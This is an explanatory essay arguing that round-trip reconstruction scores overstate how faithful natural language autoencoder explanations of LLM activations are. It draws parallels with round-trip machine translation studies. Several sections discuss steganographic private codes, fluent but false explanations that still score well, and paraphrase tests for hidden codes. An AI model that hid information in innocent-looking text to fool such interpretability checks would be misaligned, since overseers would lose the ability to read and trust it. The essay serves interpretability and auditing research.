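# Why round-trip reconstruction scores can overstate the faithfulness of natural language explanations of activations

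## How activations are turned into text and back, and how the result is scored

Between reading text and producing it, a large language model computes with long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside such models and try to work out what those numbers represent. One of their newer tools is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of language models that turns one such list into a short written explanation, then turns the explanation back into a list of numbers. The explanation counts as good if the new list resembles the original. Machine translation has a similar, older test: translate a text into another language and back, then compare the result with the original. Translation researchers have long argued over what that test shows about the intermediate translation. The same doubt applies to NLAs, since a close match might mean that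 the explanation is correct or might mean something weaker.

### What an activation is, and why anyone wants it in words

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's embedding, a vector (a list of numbers). A stack of layers then updates the vector at every position, mixing in information from earlier tokens. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, an activation has 3,584 numbers. These numbers contain information about the token, the passage around it and what is likely to come next.

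Nobody can tell what an activation represents by reading its raw numbers, and the older tools for interpreting activations are restrictive. A probe is a simple classifier that answers one question about an activation, such as whether the text is in French, so someone must choose the question first. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a few directions from a large learned dictionary, but a person or another model must then work out what each direction means. A prose explanation needs no dictionary and no question chosen in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), the paper from the AI company Anthropic that introduced NLAs, gives an example from tests of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the company's models. An early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The explanations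 mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and before the message contained any plausible cue for it. This led the researchers to check the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English paired with replies left in the original language. It is hard to see what question they could have asked a probe to find this.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) write in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that NLAs are common in the audits developers run before releasing a model.

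As Anthropic explains in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), its announcement for general readers, nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can directly check whether an explanation of it is accurate. Anthropic therefore has a second model reconstruct the activation from the explanation, and considers the explanation good if the reconstruction is close to the original.

### Three copies of one model

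An NLA starts from three copies of the same language model. One copy, the target, stays frozen. Researchers feed it ordinary text and record its activations at a single layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model.

The verbalizer, a complete copy of the target, writes the explanation. Its input is a fixed prompt asking for a description of a vector in four or five short snippets, with a placeholder token where the vector should go. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replace the placeholder's embedding with the activation, so a vector from deep inside the target enters the verbalizer at its first layer. Before inserting the activation, they multiply it by a constant that makes it much longer than a typical embedding. They suspect, but did not study carefully, that a long vector passes through the early layers more or less unchanged until it reaches layers that can use it. The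 verbalizer then generates text one token at a time with some randomness, so two runs on the same activation give different explanations. Each explanation is under 500 tokens long.

The reconstructor turns the explanation back into an activation. It is a copy of the target that keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. Its only input is the explanation, placed inside another fixed prompt, so it has no access to the original activation or text. An affine map then multiplies the reconstructor's own activation at the last token of that prompt by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) explains that the map carries one region of activation space onto another, from the states of a model that has just read a description to those of a model partway through the original text.

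### Training, before and after the warm start

Training makes the reconstruction as close as possible to the original. Write h for the original activation and ĥ for the reconstruction. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is the average squared distance between them:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two vectors. The text does not appear in this calculation, so, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, it does not have to be readable or even related in meaning to the activation. Gibberish that reliably led the reconstructor to the right vector would get a perfect score.

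The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, which has never been given a mid-network activation in place of a word, so at first it produces nonsense. In some early runs that started from this copy, the text became garbled while the reconstruction score rose.

The researchers addressed this with a warm start, a round of supervised training before the main training. They cut snippets of text at random points and recorded the target's activation at the last token of each. They then gave the same snippets to Claude Opus 4.5 and asked it for the four or five features that would be most important to a language model for predicting what comes next. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. Claude saw only the text, not the activations, so its summaries are educated guesses about what a model might be computing. The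 researchers acknowledge that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and brings in unknown biases. The verbalizer also keeps the style it learned in the warm start, short paragraphs with topic headings, through all the later training.

The warm start alone brings the score, on a scale from 0 to 1 that the next part defines, to about 0.3 or 0.4.

The two halves then train together. At each step the verbalizer writes explanations for a batch of activations, and the reconstructor turns them into vectors. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the explanation as input and the true activation as target, and each weight moves slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, because its output is a sequence of discrete words and the error's gradient cannot pass back through them. For the open models, the paper's method has the verbalizer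 write several explanations of the same activation, gives each one a reward that rises as the squared error falls, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely in future. In Bazzani and Mossing's version, trained on the open model Qwen3-8B, each of 500 rounds covers 256 activations with eight explanations apiece, or about a million explanations in all.

Training also subtracts a penalty from the verbalizer's reward, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty grows as the verbalizer's next-token probabilities move away from those it had just after the warm start. Training therefore favors departures from the style of Claude's summaries only where the gain in reconstruction outweighs the penalty, which Bazzani and Mossing give a weight of 0.01. The reconstruction loss does nothing to keep the text in readable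 English, so readability depends on the warm start and this penalty.

The NLAs in the original paper reach scores of 0.6 to 0.8. The score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain takes more steps than the last. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, by a developer with the username ceselder, reports a similar rise, from 0.53 at the start of reinforcement learning to about 0.78 after 800 steps. In each of these runs, the NLA had at least half of its final score before the verbalizer received any reward for reconstruction.

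Chalnev independently arrived at nearly the same design in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. The text-writing and text-reading models are both adapted from Qwen3-8B and trained with a supervised warm-up, followed by reinforcement learning on reconstruction quality. (Chalnev calls the text-writing model the decoder and the text-reading model the encoder, the reverse of the usage here.) The designs differ in some details. Chalnev's warm-up uses question answering and the prediction of nearby tokens, where Anthropic used summaries, and Chalnev's KL penalty measures distance from the original model. Chalnev reports a cosine similarity of about 0.8, which is not comparable to Anthropic's 0.6 to 0.8 because the two results are on different scales.

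### What the score measures

Anthropic's scale is the fraction of variance explained (FVE). It compares the reconstruction error with the error of a system that reads no explanation and always answers with the average activation, h̄:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The denominator is the variance, which measures how widely the activations scatter around their average. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, 0 means the reconstructions are no better than using the average activation every time, and a negative value means they are worse. Since both parts of the fraction are averages over many activations, FVE measures an NLA's performance on a body of text, while a single explanation has only its own squared error.

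Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. It is related to squared error here because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every activation to length 1 before computing errors. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) also rescale the reconstruction, and they state that the squared error between two vectors of length 1 is exactly 2 × (1 − cosine). Rescaling removes the activation's original length, and any information it held, from the score.

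An example with invented numbers shows how much the two scales can differ. Suppose every activation has length 1, and their average is a vector with squared length 0.6. The activations then share a strong common direction, since vectors pointing in all directions would cancel out and leave an average near zero. The variance is the average squared length of the activations minus the squared length of their average, so it is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

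A reconstructor that ignores the explanation and always returns a vector of length 1 in the common direction still gets a fairly high average cosine with the true activations. This cosine equals the length of the average vector, which is the square root of 0.6, or about 0.77. The reconstructor's FVE is about −0.13, slightly lower than if it returned the average vector itself, because stretching the guess to length 1 adds error.

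An NLA with an FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, so its average squared error is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. If its reconstructions also have length 1, the average cosine is 1 − 0.12/2 = 0.94. By the same calculation, an NLA that has only had its warm start, with an FVE of 0.35, would already have a cosine of 0.87. Reinforcement learning would then have doubled the FVE but raised the cosine only from 0.87 to 0.94.

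In this invented setting, a cosine of 0.8 gives an FVE of exactly zero. If the average vector had a squared length of only 0.1, the same cosine would give an FVE of about 0.56. We therefore can't tell whether Chalnev's figure is impressive or meaningless without knowing how strong the common direction is in those activations.

Real models also have common directions of this kind. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) treats raw cosine as unreliable because a common direction can give even unrelated inputs high similarity. It measures the problem by dividing the length of the average vector by the average length of the vectors. A ratio near 1 indicates a dominant common direction. The ratio in the invented example is 0.77.

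A raw similarity score means little without knowing what an uninformative reconstruction would have scored. FVE has such a baseline built in. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) rescales cosine similarity so that zero is the average similarity between reconstructions and activations that do not belong to them. *Exploring Generalization in NLAs*, a forum post about a small reproduction, uses a shuffled baseline, in which the reconstructor reads an explanation of one text and its output is compared with the activation from another. Any system that has learned the general shape of a layer's activations will beat a description of random noise, but to beat the shuffled baseline, an explanation must carry information about its own text.

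### The parallel with round-trip translation

Round-trip translation means translating a text into another language and back, then comparing the result with the original. The user is typically someone who cannot read the other language, such as an English writer who needs a letter in Finnish. They want to know how good the Finnish translation is but cannot judge it directly, so they run it back through a translation system and read the resulting English. Chalnev's version of the reasoning is that someone who goes from language A to language B and back should end up about where they started. The user can compare the two English texts informally, or a program can count the words and phrases they share. An NLA does the same with an activation, turning it into text and then back into an activation.

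| | Round-trip translation | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A text in the user's language | An activation from the target model |
| Intermediate text | The forward translation | The explanation |
| Return | A translation back into the user's language | The reconstructor's predicted activation |
| Score | Similarity between the two texts | FVE, or the cosine between the two vectors |

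In both columns, the score compares only the source and the return, not the text in between, which is the part people care about. But the analogy fails in three ways.

The two halves of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) are trained together to improve the round-trip score. By contrast, someone who translates a Finnish letter typically uses a system built to imitate human translations, and translates the result back only as a check. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, compares the two halves of an NLA to players in a signalling game who practise only with each other and may settle on conventions that an outsider does not share.

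Round-trip translations are hard to score because two English sentences can differ in every word and still mean the same thing, so someone has to judge whether the meaning survived. Activations are vectors, so a formula can calculate the exact error between the original and the reconstruction. But no one understands activations the way a speaker understands a language, so no one can explain how much meaning is lost when the squared error is 0.12.

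The last difference is that the letter-writer can read the original letter and the back-translation, but not the translation itself. Someone using an NLA can read only the explanation, which is in fluent English, because the activation and its reconstruction are strings of numbers. A person who knows both languages can check a disputed translation. The nearest equivalent for an explanation is to check its claims against the text that the target model was processing, and some of those claims turn out to be false. Claims about what the activation represents are harder to check, because Denamganaï's human monitor never sees the true activation and could not read it anyway.

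## What a successful round trip proves and what it leaves open

Suppose that a passage about Korean history breaks off partway through "Joseon", the name of a dynasty. An NLA takes the activation at the last token and writes that the passage is a chronicle of the Joseon court, and that the model is getting ready to finish the dynasty's name. The reconstructor then produces a vector very close to the original. Someone might take this success as support for any of four claims:

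1. The explanation is sufficient. It carries enough information for the reconstructor to recover the activation.
2. It works through ordinary meaning. The information lies in what the English words mean, so a reader who has never met this NLA could get it too.
3. It is accurate. The passage really is a chronicle of the Joseon court.
4. It is faithful. The activation really represents the unfinished name, and the model really uses it to finish the word.

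Auditors mostly want faithful explanations, since they use NLAs to find out why a model behaves as it does. A high score establishes only that the explanation is sufficient. The explanation may well have the other three properties too, but establishing that requires other evidence.

### Why a high score does mean that the text carries information

If a verbalizer ignored the activation and wrote at random, the reconstructor's best output would always be the average activation, which gives an FVE of 0. An FVE well above 0 on activations that neither the verbalizer nor the reconstructor saw in training is therefore possible only if the explanations depend on the activations.

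Denamganaï tested a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on 40 real conversations. For each conversation, the reconstructor turned the matching explanation and eight explanations of other conversations into vectors. The matching explanation's vector was closer to the true activation in all 320 comparisons.

A result by Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, shows more exactly what the score responds to. Take one particular text, z, and collect all the activations for which the verbalizer would write it. The reconstructor sees only z, so it has to return the same vector for all of them. If every vector has length 1, the lowest average error it can reach is

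lowest error for z = 2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of the activations in the collection. If they all point in nearly the same direction, their average has a length close to 1 and the error is close to 0. If they are scattered, the average is short and the error is large. Nothing else about z enters the formula. For the purposes of the score, a text is a label on a pile of activations, and a good label is one whose pile is tight.

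A high score proves that a text carries information, but the formula also shows that an informative text can fail to improve the score at all. Lek and colleagues give the example of four equally likely activations that point up, down, left and right. The text "horizontal" rules out two of them, but left and right average to zero, so the error stays at 2, the same as without the text.

### Changing every word without changing the score

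If texts are only labels, we can swap the labels and leave the piles alone. Take any one-to-one relabelling of texts, σ, which assigns each text a new text and never assigns the same one twice. Build a new verbalizer that writes σ(z) wherever the old one would have written z. Build a new reconstructor, AR′, that first undoes the relabelling and then does what the old reconstructor, AR, did. The vector that comes out is

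AR′(σ(z)) = AR(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = AR(z)

After the relabelling, every activation comes back exactly as before, so the loss and the FVE are identical. The relabelling could turn each explanation into a string of punctuation marks. It could also swap "Korean" and "Portuguese" throughout, leaving fluent English that is wrong about every Korean text. Any given FVE is compatible with the original explanations and with both relabelled versions, so it can't show that an explanation works through ordinary meaning. Researchers call a private code steganography when it is hidden in innocent-looking text.

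Private codes have appeared in practice, in early runs without a warm start, where the text became garbled as FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough further training would probably push any NLA towards a code, though they have not seen this happen in a run that began with a warm start. FVE also doesn't reliably reflect milder differences in legibility. The writing gets steadily worse over training, and in informal experiments, dropping a logarithm from the formula for the verbalizer's reward made the writing much better at the same FVE but slowed training.

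### A detail that is always wrong

Fluent but wrong explanations are more dangerous than garbled ones, which readers can easily recognize as faulty. A toy example shows how a fluent but wrong explanation can still get a high reconstruction score.

Suppose a passage is equally likely to argue for or against some proposal. The activation shifts by +a along some direction if the passage argues for the proposal, and by −a if it argues against. We hold the rest of the activation fixed and ignore the rescaling to length 1. The explanation states which side the passage takes and is correct with probability p.

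When the explanation says "for", the shift is +a with probability p and −a with probability 1 − p. The reconstructor's best guess is the average of the two, (2p − 1)a. If the explanation was right, this guess misses by 2(1 − p)a, and if it was wrong, by 2pa. The average squared error is

p × [2(1 − p)a]² + (1 − p) × [2pa]² = 4p(1 − p)a²

| How often the explanation is right | Best guess on reading "for" | Average squared error |
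|---|---|---|
| 100% | +a | 0 |
| 90% | +0.8a | 0.36a² |
| 50% | 0 | a² |
| 10% | −0.8a | 0.36a² |
| 0% | −a | 0 |

The bottom half of the table mirrors the top half. Explanations that are always wrong score perfectly, because the reconstructor has learned to take "for" as "against". Explanations that are right half the time score lowest. In this case the score measures how consistently the words go with the activation, regardless of whether they are true.

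A single false statement can still greatly increase the reconstruction error. When p is 0.9, the squared error is 0.04a² after a true statement and 3.24a² after a false one, which is 81 times as large. The verbalizer's reward at each step depends on the current reconstructor, so training would push the verbalizer to make true statements more often. When p is 0.1, the two errors are swapped, and training would push it to make false statements more often. In this model, training strengthens whichever convention is more common at the start, so the truth of the final explanations depends on the warm start.

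Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, ran something close to this experiment on Qwen2.5-7B. They asked Claude to write warm-start summaries in which every statement was false, then trained one NLA on these and another on ordinary summaries. After the warm start, the falsely trained NLA had an FVE of 0.33, against 0.61 for the ordinary one. After reinforcement learning, the scores were 0.68 and 0.70. Zhang and Turner then had Claude judge the claims in each NLA's explanations of 1,000 new texts. By Claude's scoring, 0.7% of the falsely trained NLA's claims fitted the text, against 7.6% of the ordinary one's, a roughly elevenfold difference in accuracy despite nearly equal FVE.

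This result doesn't clearly show that a reconstructor learned to invert falsehoods, because Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when told to make everything up. The last word matters a great deal. When Zhang and Turner trained another NLA on only the final paragraph of each summary, which is about the last token, it reached an FVE of 0.67. So this one true detail may have accounted for most of the score for both NLAs. Zhang and Turner also suggest that Claude's falsehoods may have varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn to exploit, as in the bottom half of the table. Their experiment does not separate the two explanations.

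The ordinary NLA doesn't follow the model case either. Its accuracy fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning, whereas accuracy in the model case would rise if the warm start had made true statements more common than chance. One likely reason is that a real detail can take hundreds of values, and the activation often doesn't contain it.

Other groups have also found that accuracy does not rise with the score. Lek and colleagues split explanations from four of Anthropic's released NLAs into separate claims and used a judge model to check them against the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported by the text or contradicted it. They also trained NLAs on three open models with the original method. In all three, an index that combines false or unsupported claims with bad writing rose along with FVE. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims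 stayed roughly flat in their work with Claude models. None of the three groups saw false claims become rarer as the score rose in NLAs with an ordinary warm start. Zhang and Turner's falsely trained NLA did become more accurate during reinforcement learning, but only from 0.08% to 0.7%.

### Do real explanations use a private code?

The relabelling argument applies to the reconstruction loss, but NLA training also uses a warm start and a KL penalty. A verbalizer that replaced its sentences with punctuation marks would incur that penalty at every token. The full training objective therefore favors ordinary English over most relabellings with the same reconstruction loss.

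The penalty is much better at preventing gibberish than at preventing wrong details. Suppose that just after the warm start, the verbalizer was about equally likely to write "trademark" or "copyright" for a certain activation. The penalty is then about the same for either word, whichever is true.

Researchers have also tested trained NLAs for codes hidden in the wording of their explanations. They reword an explanation without changing its meaning and check whether the reconstructor can still recover the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training.

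Two other changes lowered FVE substantially, possibly more so later in training. One shortened the explanation to two or three sentences, and the other rewrote it to be coherent by removing contradictory claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute the drop to the missing information, which is reasonable. But two contradictory claims can't both be true, so if removing them hurts the reconstruction, the reconstructor was probably getting some of its information from false claims.

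Dingeto reports similar tests on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The original explanations score 0.84 on the rescaled cosine, where unmatched pairs average zero.

| Change to the explanation | Share of the score that remains |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Blank out function words, such as "the" and "of" | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffle all the words | 37% |
| Blank out content words | 4% |

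This is roughly the pattern we'd expect if the reconstructor relied on the meaning of the content words. A shuffled paragraph would also lose much of its meaning for a human reader, so the large loss from shuffling is not evidence of a code.

Denamganaï preregistered the prediction that the explanations would contain a code in their wording. An outside model rewrote explanations of 60 conversations without changing their meaning. Denamganaï measured how far each rewrite moved the reconstruction, as a percentage of the distance to the reconstruction for a different conversation. The median rewrite moved it by 2.1%, while shuffling the words moved it by 15.2%, so the prediction failed.

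About 5% of the rewrites still moved the reconstruction by more than a quarter of the distance, although a judge model had passed them as keeping the meaning, and nobody could identify them by reading. Rewrites by the outside model also did slightly more damage than equally large substitutions drawn from the verbalizer's own likely words, so a small private element seems to remain. The outside model was also another version of Qwen2.5-7B, the model from which the NLA was made, so habits that both took from their original training would have survived the rewriting.

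In another test, Lek and colleagues gave explanations from the released NLAs to a model from another company, DeepSeek, which had no part in the training. Without seeing the source text, the model had to choose the true continuation of the text from ten candidates, and it was right at least 96% of the time for every NLA. An outside model can evidently get a lot of information from these explanations by reading them as English, even though most of their individual claims have no support in the text. Together, the tests are fairly good evidence that released NLAs work mainly through ordinary word meanings.

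Paraphrasing tests can't detect a code that relies on the false meaning of a claim. Suppose a verbalizer writes "copyright" whenever the subject is trademarks. A French translation of its explanation will contain the French word for copyright, and a reconstructor that handles French well will produce the same vector as before, because the translation preserves the false meaning it uses. An explanation from the bottom row of the earlier table would pass every paraphrasing test. Detecting the problem requires knowing which claims are true or using a reconstructor that never trained with this verbalizer.

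Dingeto did both in an artificial setting. The target models were small transformers trained on stories built from a template, so the true name, place and object in every story were known. In one story, a character called Mia is in a forest with a compass. The explanation puts her at a market with a mirror and scores 0.94. Changing "market" or "mirror" to another word lowers the score by about 0.1, so the reconstructor was relying on both words even though both are false. Changing "Mia", which is true, makes almost no difference.

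False wording of this kind appeared in all five runs of the standard method, even though each NLA had a warm start on correct descriptions. Dingeto then swapped in a separately trained reconstructor. For the parts of the story where the original pair had used a code, the share of claims that mattered to the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims still mattered, so the drop was not simply due to a worse reconstructor. The models are tiny, with a vocabulary of a few dozen words, and the result may not carry over to an NLA for a large model. But it shows that a warm start on true descriptions does not rule out a code.

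### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld make a different objection, about faithfulness, that would hold even if no NLA ever used a code.

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes the role an activation plays in producing the model's output. To rebuild the activation, the reconstructor needs only enough information to identify it, and the words that provide this information may not be the ones that describe its role. The score measures only how close the reconstruction is to the original vector, so an explanation can score high because of the identifying words even if its description of the role is wrong.

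An explanation might have two clauses, one stating that the activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the other that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first clause may be all the reconstructor needs. If so, we could delete the second without lowering the score. We could also replace it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only as far as the new words moved the reconstructed vector. The three versions make different predictions about what the model would do if someone altered the activation, but the score doesn't measure whether those predictions are correct.

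The other example comes from an earlier experiment at Anthropic. Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found an internal feature for Texas. When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Šekrst and Geld offer two descriptions of the Texas activation, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State". They imagine a reconstructor that recovers only what the two descriptions have in common, Texas, so both get the same score. In their view, the first description explains how the model got from Dallas to Austin, while the second only identifies Texas as active.

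The Texas example is the weaker of the two. Both descriptions are true, so at most it shows that the score doesn't distinguish a helpful description from an unhelpful one. The first description probably doesn't explain much either, because "the state where Dallas is" would describe Texas equally well in a model that had reached Texas some other way. Šekrst and Geld admit that a real activation at that position contains much more than Texas, and that the two phrases would not give the same reconstruction.

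The example about bad news depends on whether the reconstructor uses the second clause. Suppose the verbalizer writes about softening bad news for some activations and about social class for others, and these activations really do differ. The reconstructor will then learn to use the clause, so writing the wrong one will make the reconstruction less accurate and lower the verbalizer's reward, just as a false "for" lowered it 81 times as much as a true one did.

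Šekrst and Geld concede that clauses can affect the reconstruction, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have changed a model's behavior by editing words in an explanation. But they reply that the score still rewards a clause only for that effect. For example, a verbalizer might write "deciding to soften bad news" for every apologetic passage, whether or not the model is deciding anything. Because the clause would reliably accompany a certain group of activations, the reconstructor would use it, and it would raise the score while being false about the role. This is the relabelling argument applied to roles. I find the reply convincing for consistent errors, but the score does penalize haphazard errors in clauses that the reconstructor uses. How much protection this gives depends on how often clauses are idle.

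### How often a false claim costs nothing

Dingeto measured this directly on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from explanations of ordinary web text, changed each one to a false alternative, and left the rest of the explanation unchanged. Only 2.1% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05, and 4.2% lowered it by more than 0.02.

These figures are lower bounds, because the method misses a lot. In a control, a related test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Dividing the 4.2% by 0.28 as a crude correction would give 15%, still leaving more than four in five specific claims idle. Dingeto's explanation is that most of the specific facts are missing from the activation. A simple probe was about a third as good at recovering specific facts as it was at recovering the general subject.

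Denamganaï reached a similar result using a different method. A separate model made one claim in each explanation false, in one case by changing "trademark" to "copyright", and the reconstructor then reconstructed the activation from each version. Across 35 conversations, the original explanation came closer to the true activation in 60.2% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. With so few conversations, this result is statistically compatible with guessing. On average, the false version increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much.

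Training does remove some text that doesn't help reconstruction. Zhang and Turner added the same sentence, modeled on Cato's call to destroy Carthage, to every warm-start summary, and the verbalizer learned to end every explanation with it. Reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 steps, about an eighth of the run. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that never changes takes up space that could go to words that vary with the activation.

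So many idle claims probably survive because most false claims are only partly idle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an explanation that says a passage cites the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a Korean royal chronicle. The passage is about Korean historical records but never names that source. The false claim still gives the reconstructor useful information: the text is Korean, historical and official. Only the choice of this particular chronicle makes no difference. Dingeto and Denamganaï changed details of this kind, which would explain why their changes had so little effect. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead deleted whole claims, false claims related to the text mattered more than unrelated ones. If this is right, a single claim often contains both words that affect the reconstruction and words that don't, whereas in the example about bad news they were in separate clauses.

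These figures all concern claims about the input text. Nobody has a comparable figure for claims about an activation's role because, as Denamganaï points out, testing them would require knowing the truth about the model's internal state. The closest evidence comes from Bazzani and Mossing, who gave Qwen3-8B math problems and told it to reply immediately with a number, so it had to do any working internally. They then checked whether the explanation at the last token before the answer mentioned a plausible method, such as Vieta's formulas. Explanations did so increasingly often over the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, then less often, even though the reconstruction reward kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that mentioning the method doesn't improve reconstruction enough for training to preserve it.

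We would expect this if reconstruction rewards identifying an activation more than describing its role. But this is one measure, and the judge checked only whether the method was plausible, not whether the model had used it. On other tests, the same NLAs kept improving for most of the training. One of these tests checked whether the explanations revealed a word that models had been trained to keep secret.

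Šekrst and Geld propose testing a single explanation by editing only the clause about the activation's role and running the reconstructor again. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score doesn't support that clause, and they would label it unverified. If it does change, researchers can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's own activation and see whether the model's behavior changes as the clause predicts.

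## What machine translation learned about round-trip scores

Since 2005, translation researchers have used human judgments and human reference translations to measure how far users can trust a round-trip score.

### The case against

By the early 2000s, many users of free translation websites checked the results with round trips. Specialists thought this check was unreliable, but there was almost no evidence of how unreliable it was. Somers (2005) set out to provide some in *Round-Trip Translation*, beginning with single sentences that show how the check can fail.

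Babelfish, a free translation service, turned "Select this link to look at our home page" into quite acceptable Italian, but translated it back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page." A user who read only the English would have rejected a usable translation. The same user would have accepted Babelfish's Portuguese for "tit for tat", because it came back as "tit for tat", even though the Portuguese, "melharuco para o tat", is meaningless. A round trip can therefore give a bad result because of the return step alone, or a good one despite a bad outward step. Even two human translators would not restore the original word for word.

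Errors of this kind might still average out over a longer text, so Somers tested two practical uses of round trips, one of which was choosing a system. Somers took four texts of about 100 sentences each, two from the websites of French tourist offices and two from the proceedings of the European Parliament, and translated each into another language and back with five free systems. Somers then used two automatic measures, BLEU and the F-score, to compare the 20 forward translations with human references and the 20 round trips with the original texts. BLEU counts how many short runs of words in the output also occur in the comparison text. The F-score also counts matching words, but balances the share of the output that matches against the share of the comparison text that it covers.

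The correlation between forward and round-trip scores was −0.04 with BLEU and 0.61 with the F-score, where 1 means the scores rise together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relationship. For two of the four texts, the system with the best forward translation ranked fourth or fifth out of five on the round trip.

The other use was to test whether a text is suitable for machine translation. Somers used one system to translate three texts that had proved hard and three easy ones: Goldilocks, Canadian weather forecasts and entries from a tourist's phrase book. The easy texts had clearly better forward BLEU scores, but the round-trip scores of all six were about the same. The correlation between forward and round-trip scores was −0.31 for BLEU and 0.59 for the F-score. Somers concluded that round-trip translation was good for "absolutely nothing".

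That claim is stronger than the results support. The second experiment used only six texts, too few for either of its correlations to mean much, and the first experiment's correlation of 0.61 is moderate, though Somers called it nowhere near useful. The automatic measures are a bigger problem. One round trip began "Everyone of which here delighted become us that the courts it released have" and still scored 0.59 on BLEU, because it contained about two-thirds of the original words. Somers acknowledged this and wanted to repeat the work with human ratings. Without those ratings, we can't tell whether round trips contain little information about quality or whether BLEU fails to detect it.

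A year later, van Zaanen and Zwarts (2006), in *Unsupervised measurement of translation quality using multi-engine, bi-directional translation*, used several translation systems to reduce the effect of any one system's errors, but still found that round trips could not measure translation quality. The two studies are not fully independent, because Somers did the earlier one while visiting Macquarie University and ran the translations and computed the scores with software by van Zaanen and Zwarts.

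### Human ratings

Aiken and Park (2010), in *The Efficacy of Round-trip Translation for MT Evaluation*, used human ratings. They took ten English passages, ranging from a children's story to a paragraph on education in developing economies. A fluent Korean speaker and Google Translate each translated the passages into Korean. Google Translate then translated both Korean versions back into English, and a native English speaker rated how understandable the results were, from 0 to 100.

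Human ratings of the round trips correlated at 0.65 with ratings of the translations from human-written Korean (p = 0.04). Aiken and Park concluded that a round trip was a good predictor of one-way accuracy. They also found no significant correlation between BLEU and the human ratings for either set, which is consistent with the suspicion that BLEU was at fault in the earlier work.

Other researchers still cite this study in defense of round trips, but it did not test whether a good round trip means that a letter-writer's forward translation is good. Its "one-way" translation ran from Korean into English and started from good human-written Korean. The forward translation in the round trip ran from English into Korean, and nobody rated it. Both sets of English came from the same passages and the same Korean-to-English system, so we would expect their ratings to correlate even if Google's Korean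 was poor. The round trip got the higher rating in five of the ten passages despite its extra machine step, though with one rater and ten passages, that could be noise. The correlation is also hardly higher than the 0.61 that Somers had dismissed.

Aiken and Park also compared how 32 languages ranked on round-trip and one-way translation. Students had rated round trips of 15 sentences through each language, and two other studies had rated one-way translations into English. The rankings correlated only weakly (about 0.29 and 0.33), and neither correlation was statistically significant. The studies had used different sentences, so even a strong correlation would have been hard to interpret.

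### Comparing meanings instead of words

By 2020, language models offered a way to compare the meanings of two sentences automatically. Moon, Cho and Park (2020) applied this to round trips in *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation*. In one of their examples, "We know it won't change students' behaviour instantly" was translated into German and back, becoming "We know that it will not change student behavior immediately." The meaning is intact, but this round trip's BLEU score ranked 1,947th out of 1,997 in its test set.

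Moon and colleagues tried two replacements. SBERT turns each sentence into a single vector, and the score is the cosine between the two vectors. BERTScore matches words or parts of words between the sentences, using a vector for each, and gives rare ones more weight. The same round trip ranked 1,001st with SBERT and 1,033rd with BERTScore.

The main test used data from WMT19, the 2019 round of an annual translation competition. Human raters had scored translations by 11 to 22 systems in each of 15 language pairs. Moon and colleagues used Google Translate to translate the systems' output back into the source language, averaged the round-trip scores for each system, and correlated these averages with the human scores.

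| Measure | Average correlation, into English | Average correlation, out of English |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip, scored with BLEU | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Round trip, scored with BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| YiSi-2, an earlier measure that needs no reference | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| BLEU against a human reference | 0.91 | 0.91 |

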